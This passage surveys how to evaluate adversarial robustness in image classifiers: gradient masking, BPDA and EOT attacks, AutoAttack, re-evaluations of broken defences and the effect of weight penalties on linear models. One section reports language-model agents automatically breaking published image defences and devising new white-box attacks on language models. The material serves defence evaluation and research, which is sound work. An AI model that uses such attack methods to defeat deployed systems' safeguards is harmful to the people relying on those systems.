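Proof tools now attempt much larger networks than the one in the 2017 study. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks on an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, where the attacker may alter anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Other tasks still use cut-down models. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the budget is 1/255, an eighth of the 8/255 that attacks on CIFAR-10 usually get. (A different kind of certificate, which holds with high probability, comes from classifying many noisy copies of an image, sometimes after a denoiser has cleaned them.)

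The reliability of a certificate also depends on the software that issues it. Three established verifiers certified some of the SoundnessBench networks as robust on images where Zhou and colleagues had planted a counterexample. Two of the three shared a code library that handled pooling layers as if their windows never overlapped or left gaps, and gave no warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. Ladner and colleagues add that many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the networks run on rounded numbers, so rounding can change how a network classifies examples very close to a decision boundary.

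### Average distance, robust accuracy and clean error

Ranking models by their average minimum distortion can mislead, even when the distances are exact. Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly. Model A has minimum distortions of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, with a mean of 2. Model B has a minimum distortion of 1.8 for every image. A is more robust on average, but an attacker with a budget of 1.6 can change A's label on three of the five images and B's on none.

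| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 40% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |

The table samples each model's accuracy-against-budget curve, which plots

$$A(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images with } C(x)=y \text{ and } \delta^*(x)>\varepsilon .$$

The average distance is the area under this curve, $\int_0^\infty A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$, if images the classifier already gets wrong count as zero. In model A, 0.6 of the average of 2 comes from budgets between 2 and 5, where only one image is still classified correctly. That image raises A's average without making the other four any more robust.

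Model B is the better choice against an attacker limited to a budget of 1.6, and model A is better at 1.9. A single figure for robust accuracy could therefore also mislead if someone picked the budget after seeing the results. It is safest to fix the budget beforehand from the threat model and publish the whole curve of accuracy against budget. An attack that searches for the smallest change, such as L-BFGS or DeepFool, gives the whole curve from one run per image, while PGD works at a fixed budget and needs a new run for each point.

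The curve gives clean accuracy at $\varepsilon=0$. The curve would start at only 80% on test images for the softmax model with the strongest weight decay in the 2013 comparison.

Attack success rates don't reflect low clean accuracy because they usually cover only images that the classifier got right without the attack. If an attack lowers a heavily regularised model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and a lightly regularised model's from 95% to 57%, its success rate is 17% on the first and 40% on the second, even though the second is more accurate both with and without the attack. Reporting robust accuracy next to clean accuracy has become standard, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, and readers should ask for clean accuracy when a claim omits it.

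### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking is the most common reason for an attack to fail on a model that is easy to fool. The gradients don't lead PGD to adversarial examples, even though some exist close to the original image. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. "Shattered" gradients don't exist or are wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. "Stochastic" gradients change from one run to the next because the defence includes random steps. "Vanishing or exploding" gradients arise when the defence feeds an image through a long chain of computations, so that computing the gradient multiplies many derivatives together.

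Masking can also arise by accident. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers train on, turns the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. With two classes and logits $z_y$ and $z_o$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_o), \qquad 1-p_y=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_y-z_o}} .$$

If the logits are 10 apart, the factor $1-p_y$ is about 0.00005. If they are 1,000 apart, a computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant does not change the predicted labels, but it made PGD far more effective against this model.

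PGD results can be especially misleading in comparisons of weight penalties, because a penalty changes the size of the logits. A network with almost no weight decay may have such large logits that PGD fails on it, and the test would then understate how much weight decay improves robustness. Sigmoid units carry a similar risk, since their derivative is close to zero for large positive or negative inputs.

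Athalye and colleagues list signs that the gradients are misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterated one. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
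- A larger budget does not lower accuracy.

The unlimited-budget test takes little compute and is easy to interpret. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, cannot exceed 10% at this budget. A measured accuracy of 40% would mean that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

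Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their white-box attack, but 67% against examples transferred from another model. The lower accuracy under the black-box attack suggests that the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples.

None of the signs proves masking, and their absence does not rule it out. Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case.

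### Testing a defence in order

Testing a defence requires a claim specific enough to be proved false. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. Limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps or fewer adds nothing meaningful to such a claim, because a defence that only slows attacks does not make the classifier more robust.

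The attack should then target the whole system, including anything that processes the image before the classifier. For an autoencoder used as a filter, the attack follows the gradient of $C(g(f(x)))$ back through the classifier, the decoder and the encoder to the pixels. This is often sufficient when every part is differentiable, and Carlini and Wagner used it to get past MagNet, a defence that filters images through autoencoders. Weight penalties and encoder pretraining are simpler to test because they add no component at test time, so the defended classifier is an ordinary network with different weights.

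Some filters contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues deal with these using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real step $h$ on the way forward but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since a filter is meant to return almost the same image, $h(x)\approx x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity, which gives

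$$\nabla_x F(h(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x F(x)\Big|_{x=h(\hat x)},$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output or loss. In words, the attack filters the current image, computes the gradient at the filtered image, and applies it to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. Using the stand-in in both directions works much less well or not at all, because the attack is then aimed at a different system.

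If the defence is random, for example because it adds noise before denoising, a single gradient describes only one draw of the noise. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[F(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x F(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x F(t_j(x)).$$

In the 2018 study, ten draws per step were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA and EOT can be combined to attack a filter that is both random and non-differentiable.

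Once gradients are available, the next step is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. It consists of four attacks:

- PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and restarts from the best point so far.
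- The same method, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image.

The scale-free loss deals with the logit problem directly. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

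where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the fraction unchanged.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. It is still commonly used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it at several $L_\infty$ budgets on 1,024 images. But other attacks keep finding lower accuracies than AutoAttack did, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack figure (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

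Square Attack already gives one gradient-free result. An evaluator would do well to also run a longer query attack, sample at random within the budget, or transfer examples from an undefended copy of the model. If any of these beats the gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading, and the evaluator should repair them before trusting any of the results.

The last step is an adaptive attack, designed after studying the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when it fails. A defence with many parts often depends on one or two of them, so those are the parts to attack. The loss also needs checking, because in several published tests a higher loss did not mean that the classifier was closer to an error, and even a perfect search on such a loss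 can miss adversarial examples. A useful alternative is to alter the image so that its features at some inner layer match those of an image from another class, which often gets past defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

An attack should run until more iterations stop lowering accuracy. Athalye and colleagues needed between 100 and 10,000 iterations. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If the model classifies 60% of the images correctly under each of two attacks but only 35% correctly under both, the robust accuracy to report is 35%.

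### What re-evaluations found

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. The table lists the cases with clear figures from before and after the attacks.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
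|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet, root-mean-square 0.05 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

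PixelDefend is the closest of these to an autoencoder filter, because it uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because the gradients vanish over so many steps, but BPDA avoided computing the gradients through those steps.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the model can generate, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence is imperfect and altered them, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The existence of these examples is evidence against the hope that adversarial examples always lie outside the range of plausible images.

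The two defences that did not rely on masking were adversarial training and a close variant of it. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30%, as the table shows, because the combined model was trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one. Tramèr and colleagues later found that several other combinations were also less robust than adversarial training alone.

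Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, though nearly all had already faced some adaptive attack. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended model. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

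Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, but they chose these cases to illustrate different ideas, so the result cannot be read as a failure rate for defences in general. They showed that the published tests had not established that the techniques improve robustness, but they also say that some of the techniques might still do so in another form.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with no tuning for individual defences, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of the models, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

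*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several newer cases that follow the same pattern. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, lost its apparent robustness once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the noise. Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings of its batch size, learning rate and loss weight. Another attack described in the review reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models.

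A network trained with a weight penalty or autoencoder pretraining should be compared with the same network trained without it and attacked just as hard. A gain of a few points means little if one model was attacked more carefully than the other.

### Language models as attackers

By 2025, language-model agents could produce some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had written five years earlier could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and asked them for 1,000 adversarial images per defence, with perturbations of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. An attack counted as successful if it reduced robust accuracy to below half of clean accuracy.

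The benchmark has 51 implementations from research code and 24 from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten known defences to be easy to read. Of 211 papers with public code, the team could get only 46 to run. The others failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

The agents worked in the same four stages a person would: running the defended model, making it differentiable, trying FGSM, and extending it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11. When it failed after getting a gradient, it had usually not recognised that the gradient was masked. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the course exercises, breaking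 18 of 24, but broke only 6 of the 51 research implementations.

The rates had risen by the time the benchmark appeared at a conference that July. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%.

The models in these tests are now several generations old, so the 2025 figures are best read as a lower bound for current models. Agents have also progressed from applying known attacks to designing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though attacking a language model is a different task from altering an image.

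Someone testing a defence can use an agent as a cheap extra attacker. The runs in the first version of the benchmark cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence. A successful run shows that the defence fails on the images where the attack worked, provided that someone checks that the changes stay within the perturbation budget. A run may fail only because the agent could not get the code to work.

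### What a sound test leaves unmeasured

A careful test covers one norm, and robustness in one norm can imply very little about robustness in another. A perturbation changes no single value by more than its $L_2$ length, so a classifier that withstands every $L_\infty$ perturbation up to $\varepsilon$ also withstands every $L_2$ perturbation up to $\varepsilon$. But at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, this guarantee covers only $L_2$ lengths up to 0.031, the length of a perturbation that changes one of the image's 3,072 values by 8 levels out of 255. Conversely, for $L_2$ robustness to cover every $L_\infty$ perturbation up to 8/255, a classifier would have to withstand $L_2$ perturbations up to $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.7$.

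Measured robustness also varies widely between attacks. Talluri evaluated leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robust accuracy. An earlier benchmark in the same review tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging type for each model.

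The result also depends on which images are tested. With 1,000 images, the sampling uncertainty alone is about three percentage points either way, which is more than some of the gains that papers report for partial defences. A larger sample from the same collection reduces that uncertainty but does not show how the defence performs on images from another camera or another set of classes. Repeating the test on new data is especially important for an autoencoder, because its features depend on the images it learned to reconstruct. Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial training had made 7 of their 35 cases worse, and they left open how to choose test images that represent a network's behaviour well.

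A sound white-box test covers attackers who know less about the classifier, as long as they keep to the same perturbation budget. It does not cover an attacker who rotates the image, puts a sticker on the object before it is photographed, or adds altered images to the training set.

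## Choosing a weight penalty for a linear classifier

A short formula gives the smallest change to an input that alters a linear classifier's label, so the classifier's robustness can be measured without running an attack. This removes the doubt about attack strength that affects the results for networks. The formula also shows which weight penalty suits each type of threat.

### Distance to a linear boundary

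Take a classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, that computes a score $s(x)=w^\top x+b$ and returns its sign. A change $r$ shifts the score by $w^\top r$, so an attacker has to cancel the whole of $|s(x)|$ to reach the boundary. Among changes of a given Euclidean length, the one parallel to $w$ shifts the score most, by $\|r\|_2\|w\|_2$. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, the FGSM step is the best attack and shifts the score by $\|r\|_\infty\|w\|_1$. Setting each shift equal to $|s(x)|$ gives the distances

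$$d_2(x)=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad d_\infty(x)=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule that, for an attack measured in the $L_p$ norm, an input's distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the classifier's score divided by the $L_q$ norm of the weights, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The $L_q$ norm is called the dual of the $L_p$ norm. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual, and $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are duals of each other.

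For example, let $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,\,0.5)$. The score is 5. Since $\|w\|_2=5$, the $L_2$ distance to the boundary is 1, and the change $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$ reaches it. Since $\|w\|_1=7$, the $L_\infty$ distance is $5/7$, or about 0.71, and lowering both values of $x$ by that amount reaches the boundary. Halving the weights to $(1.5,\,2)$ halves the score to 2.5 and the norms to 2.5 and 3.5, so the distances do not change.

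The formulas ignore the limits on pixel values. Both changes in the example make the second value negative, which a valid image does not allow. The true minimum distortion can therefore be larger than the formula gives but never smaller. This makes the formula's result a robustness certificate for any linear classifier, and it takes almost no computation, whereas certificates for deep networks take a great deal.

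With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and score $s_k$, and the attacker goes for whichever wrong class is closest:

$$d_2(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_k(x)}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

For an $L_\infty$ attack, the $L_1$ norm replaces the $L_2$ norm in the denominator.

The distance formula also qualifies Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that having many inputs makes a linear model vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the perturbations needed an $L_2$ length of 4.6 on the small images and 31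 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

### How a penalty turns the boundary

As the halving example confirms, a penalty can help only if training with it arrives at a different boundary.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain how this happens. Let $d(x)$ be the Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary, with a minus sign on the negative side. Then $s(x)=\|w\|_2\,d(x)$, and the logistic loss on the image is

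$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,y\,d(x)}\big).$$

The norm of the weights determines how sharply the loss distinguishes between images at different distances from the decision boundary. Suppose one image is 2 units from the boundary on the correct side and another is 1 unit from it on the wrong side. With a weight norm of 10, moving the misclassified image changes the loss about 500 million times as much as moving the correctly classified one the same small distance, so the correctly classified image has almost no effect on training. With a norm of 0.01, the two effects differ by only 1.5%.

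When the weights are large, then, training minimises the distances by which images fall on the wrong side. When they are small, every image counts almost equally, and minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average signed distance

$$d_{\text{adv}}=\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)} y\,d(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. The same holds for the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,s(x))$, which support vector machines (SVMs) use.

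If the two classes have equally many images, the bias cancels from this average and leaves

$$d_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2\,\cos\theta .$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average images of the two classes, and $\theta$, the tilting angle, is the angle between $w$ and the line joining them. The training data determine everything except $\theta$. The average distance is greatest at $\theta=0$, where $w$ has the same direction as in the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the closer average image. Strong L2 decay turns the boundary towards that classifier's boundary.

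With weak weight decay, the boundary can tilt to fit a few awkward training images. It tilts most easily along directions in which the images hardly vary, because this changes few labels. In one of Tanay and Griffin's 2016 calculations, the images' variance along one direction is a millionth of their variance along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of images. If that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the tilt also cuts the images' average distance to the boundary by a factor of 6.3. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

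Tanay and Griffin found the same pattern with SVMs trained on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven penalty strengths, each ten times weaker than the last. The tilting angle rose from about 4° with the strongest penalty to 83° with the weakest, which by the formula cuts the average distance to an eighth. Test error was lowest at a penalty 1,000 times weaker than the strongest. Any weaker penalty made the classifier both less accurate and easier to fool, so raising the penalty to that level improves both accuracy and robustness. Raising it further increases the distance but reduces accuracy. The amount of tilt also depends on the task. In their 2018 experiments, overfitting was much worse for 7s against 9s than for 0s against 1s.

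Very strong decay can leave the boundary poorly placed, and the resulting errors are easy to mistake for a necessary consequence of robustness. Since $d_{\text{adv}}$ does not depend on $b$, training does little to correct the boundary's position once its direction is right. Tanay and Griffin report very high training and test errors for this reason on 1s against 8s at the strongest setting. Refitting $b$ with $w$ fixed should recover much of the accuracy, and it leaves the average distance unchanged.

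Standardising the pixels causes a worse problem. Many pipelines divide each pixel by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before training. A weight $v_i$ on the standardised pixel is a weight $w_i=v_i/\sigma_i$ on the original one, so the penalty becomes

$$\sum_i v_i^2=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,w_i^2 .$$

Standardising the pixels makes the penalty on a border pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01 1,600 times weaker than the penalty on a central pixel with a standard deviation of 0.4. The boundary tilts along these nearly constant border pixels. When Tanay and Griffin standardised the 3s and 7s and chose the penalty for best accuracy, test error was low, at 1.2%, but the tilting angle was about 86°, worse than with any penalty on the raw pixels. Whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels in the same way, gave 1.5% error and an angle of almost 90°, and changes of around $10^{-18}$ then altered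 the label. Training on raw pixel values avoids this problem, as does converting the weights back to pixel units before penalising them.

### A penalty inside the loss

Adversarial training of a linear classifier also produces a weight penalty, but in a different place. Write $m=y(w^\top x+b)$ for the margin of an image, which is positive when the label is correct. The worst change within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The average worst-case logistic loss is therefore

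$$\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

while ordinary training with an L1 penalty minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that the worst-case loss from Goodfellow and colleagues leaves the label out of the perturbation, so it penalises the two classes differently. Taken literally, it rewards a large norm on images of the negative class. Anyone copying the loss should therefore check the signs.

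The pressure to shrink the norm is always $\lambda$ when the norm is outside the loss, but depends on the image when the norm is inside. In that case, the pressure is $\varepsilon$ times a fraction that is close to 1 for badly misclassified images and close to 0 for images that stay well inside their class even after the attack. The table gives this pressure for $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\|w\|_1=8$, so the attack lowers every margin by 2.

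| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Pressure on $\lVert w\rVert_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.00008 |

Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in adversarial training because its penalty fades once the classifier is confident enough, while an L1 penalty keeps shrinking weights that already resist the attack. Galloway and colleagues reply that the penalty did not fade in their own runs on 3s and 7s at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

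Both can be right, because the outcome depends on whether a linear boundary can separate the training images under every allowed change. If it can, the weights may grow without limit and the penalty fades. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent on the worst-case loss then converges to the direction that maximises the smallest margin left after the attack, for weights of fixed $L_2$ length. Ordinary training on separable data converges to the direction with the largest margin on the unaltered images.

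One of their examples has two training points, $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, both labelled $+1$, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 and no bias. Ordinary training approaches the direction $(2,1)$. Adversarial training approaches $(1,0)$, which ignores the second value because the attacker can cancel it at the first point. By the distance formulas, this increases the closest point's distance from the boundary from 0.42 to 0.5 in $L_\infty$, but reduces it from 0.56 to 0.5 in $L_2$. Convergence is also very slow. The error in the direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, which is still 0.19 after a million steps, so stopping early gives a different classifier.

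If no linear boundary can withstand the whole budget, as with the 3s and 7s at 0.25, some images always stay in the upper rows of the table and the penalty stays on. With a large enough budget it removes every weight. For two classes of equal size, the worst-case loss is lowest at $w=0$ whenever

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_\infty ,$$

that is, when the budget is at least half the largest difference between the two average images at any pixel. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.5 always meets this condition. That explains why Galloway and colleagues could not train their classifier at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Just below the threshold, only the few pixels with the largest differences keep any weight.

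Galloway and colleagues also warn that a strong penalty inside the loss could teach a classifier to prefer wrong answers. The exact minimum does not have this problem, because setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of $\ln 2$, and any solution with a loss of $\ln 2$ or less has an average margin of zero or more on the training images. The warning could still apply to runs that stop before reaching the minimum.

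The two positions of the penalty differ in the same way in linear regression. When a model has enough weights to fit its training data exactly, L1 and L2 penalties give an exact fit only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that adversarial training gives an exact fit for every perturbation budget below a threshold, and that the change at the threshold is abrupt.

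### When a penalty equals robust training

For some losses and attackers, a penalty outside the loss is exactly equivalent to training against an attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this for the hinge loss. In the notation used here, with $\|\cdot\|_q$ the dual of the attacker's norm,

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|r_i\|_p\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^N \max\!\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+r_i)+b)\big)
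=\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_q+\sum_{i=1}^N \max\!\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big).$$

The left side describes a classifier chosen to minimise the total loss when an attacker alters the training images to make that loss as high as possible. The right side describes an ordinary SVM with a norm penalty.

The proof is based on the attacker's best strategy. The hinge loss increases linearly as an image's margin falls below 1, so if at least one training image is misclassified, the attacker can use the whole budget $c$ on it and raise the loss by exactly $c\|w\|_q$. Splitting the budget among several images never raises the loss by more.

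The equivalence therefore has conditions:

- No linear boundary separates the training images perfectly. If one does, the attacker may waste part of the budget moving an image across the flat part of the loss, and the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the attacked loss.
- The attacker has one budget for the whole training set, to divide among the images at will.
- The penalty is the norm itself, not its square. The usual squared penalty gives the same family of classifiers as its strength varies, but the same number no longer means the same budget.

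In this result, the attacker has one budget for all the training images, while in adversarial training the attacker may change every image by up to $\varepsilon$. With 12,000 training images, a penalty with $c=1$ protects against a total change of 1, or about 0.00008 per image if the attacker spreads it evenly. Protecting against a change of 0.25 to every image would take $c=3{,}000$, which would also protect against an attacker who puts the entire 3,000 into one image. Xu and colleagues consider per-image budgets overly conservative for this reason, but they had noisy data in mind, and someone attacking a deployed classifier can alter every image it receives.

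How the attacker's budget is shared among examples has the same effect in linear regression. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) gives formulas for an attacker who must keep the root-mean-square change over the whole data set within $\delta$. The worst root-mean-square error is then the ordinary one plus $\delta\|w\|_q$, so the penalty is outside the loss. If each example has its own limit instead, the problem becomes adversarial training, and the penalty is inside the loss.

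Xu and colleagues conclude from their proof that the penalty should be chosen by looking at how the data vary. They suggest splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the penalty's norm and strength to fit the disturbance. They also explain that standardising often improves accuracy because it allows for natural variation being larger in some features than in others. An attacker with the same budget at every pixel has no reason to follow natural variation, which is why standardising ruined robustness in Tanay and Griffin's experiment even though it improved accuracy.

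### Weight penalties against adversarial training on 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues compared the two approaches on the task of telling MNIST 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained logistic regression on this task, with 1.6% error on clean images and 99% error under FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$. FGSM is exact for such a model, so gradient masking cannot distort these figures.

| Classifier | Clean error | Error at $L_\infty$ 0.25 |
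|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no further training | 5.2% | 60% |
| The same weights, trained with L2 decay ($\lambda=0.05$) | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay ($\lambda=3.25$) | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 decay ($\lambda=3.25$) | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay ($\lambda=32$) | not given | 25% |
| FGSM training ($\varepsilon=0.25$) | about 4% | 29% |

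L2 decay cut the error under attack by 40 percentage points and raised the clean error by 2.4 points. An untrained classifier whose weights are the difference between the two average images achieved almost all of that gain. This strongly supports the tilting account, since those weights have a tilting angle of zero.

The models with a clean error of about 4% can be compared fairly. L1 decay did much better than L2 decay against this $L_\infty$ attack, as the distance formula predicts, and FGSM training did better still. The 25% for very strong L1 decay is harder to judge without that model's clean error.

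The values of $\lambda$ are not a reliable guide for other software. Galloway and colleagues write the L1 objective as the average loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. For two classes of equal size, $w=0$ minimises that objective whenever $\lambda\ge\frac14\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_\infty$, and this threshold is at most 0.25 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A penalty of $\lambda=32$ would therefore have set every weight to zero, so their code must multiply $\|w\|_1$ by a number smaller than $\lambda$.

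A budget of 0.25 is also severe for a linear model. Galloway and colleagues show altered digits that their L2 model still classifies correctly, and the average 3 is plainly visible in the 7s. They consider these images ambiguous even to people. To fool a classifier whose tilting angle is near zero, an attacker has to make the image look partly like the other digit.

The next test reversed the ranking. It set a few pixels to full brightness, rather than changing every pixel a little, at the positions where the FGSM-trained and L1-penalised models had their largest positive and negative weights. About 20 of the 784 pixels were enough to reduce the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance or below. The undefended model, which had failed almost completely under FGSM, resisted this attack well, and the L2 model was reasonably robust to both attacks.

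The reversal comes from how the weights are distributed. Changing $k$ pixels within the range 0 to 1 can shift the score by at most the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. For example, suppose one classifier has 784 weights of 0.01 and another has 20 weights of 0.392 and zeros elsewhere. Both have an $L_1$ norm of 7.84, so an $L_\infty$ attack of 0.25 shifts either score by 1.96. Changing 20 pixels shifts the first score by at most 0.2 and the second by up to 7.84. An L1 penalty and FGSM training both favour the second arrangement.

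However, the test was not equally hard for every model. The attack used pixels that mattered to the FGSM-trained and L1-penalised models, and Galloway and colleagues call it a black-box attack. The undefended model may have done well only because the attack did not target its largest weights. The weakness of the FGSM-trained model is well established, but the ranking of the other models is less certain.

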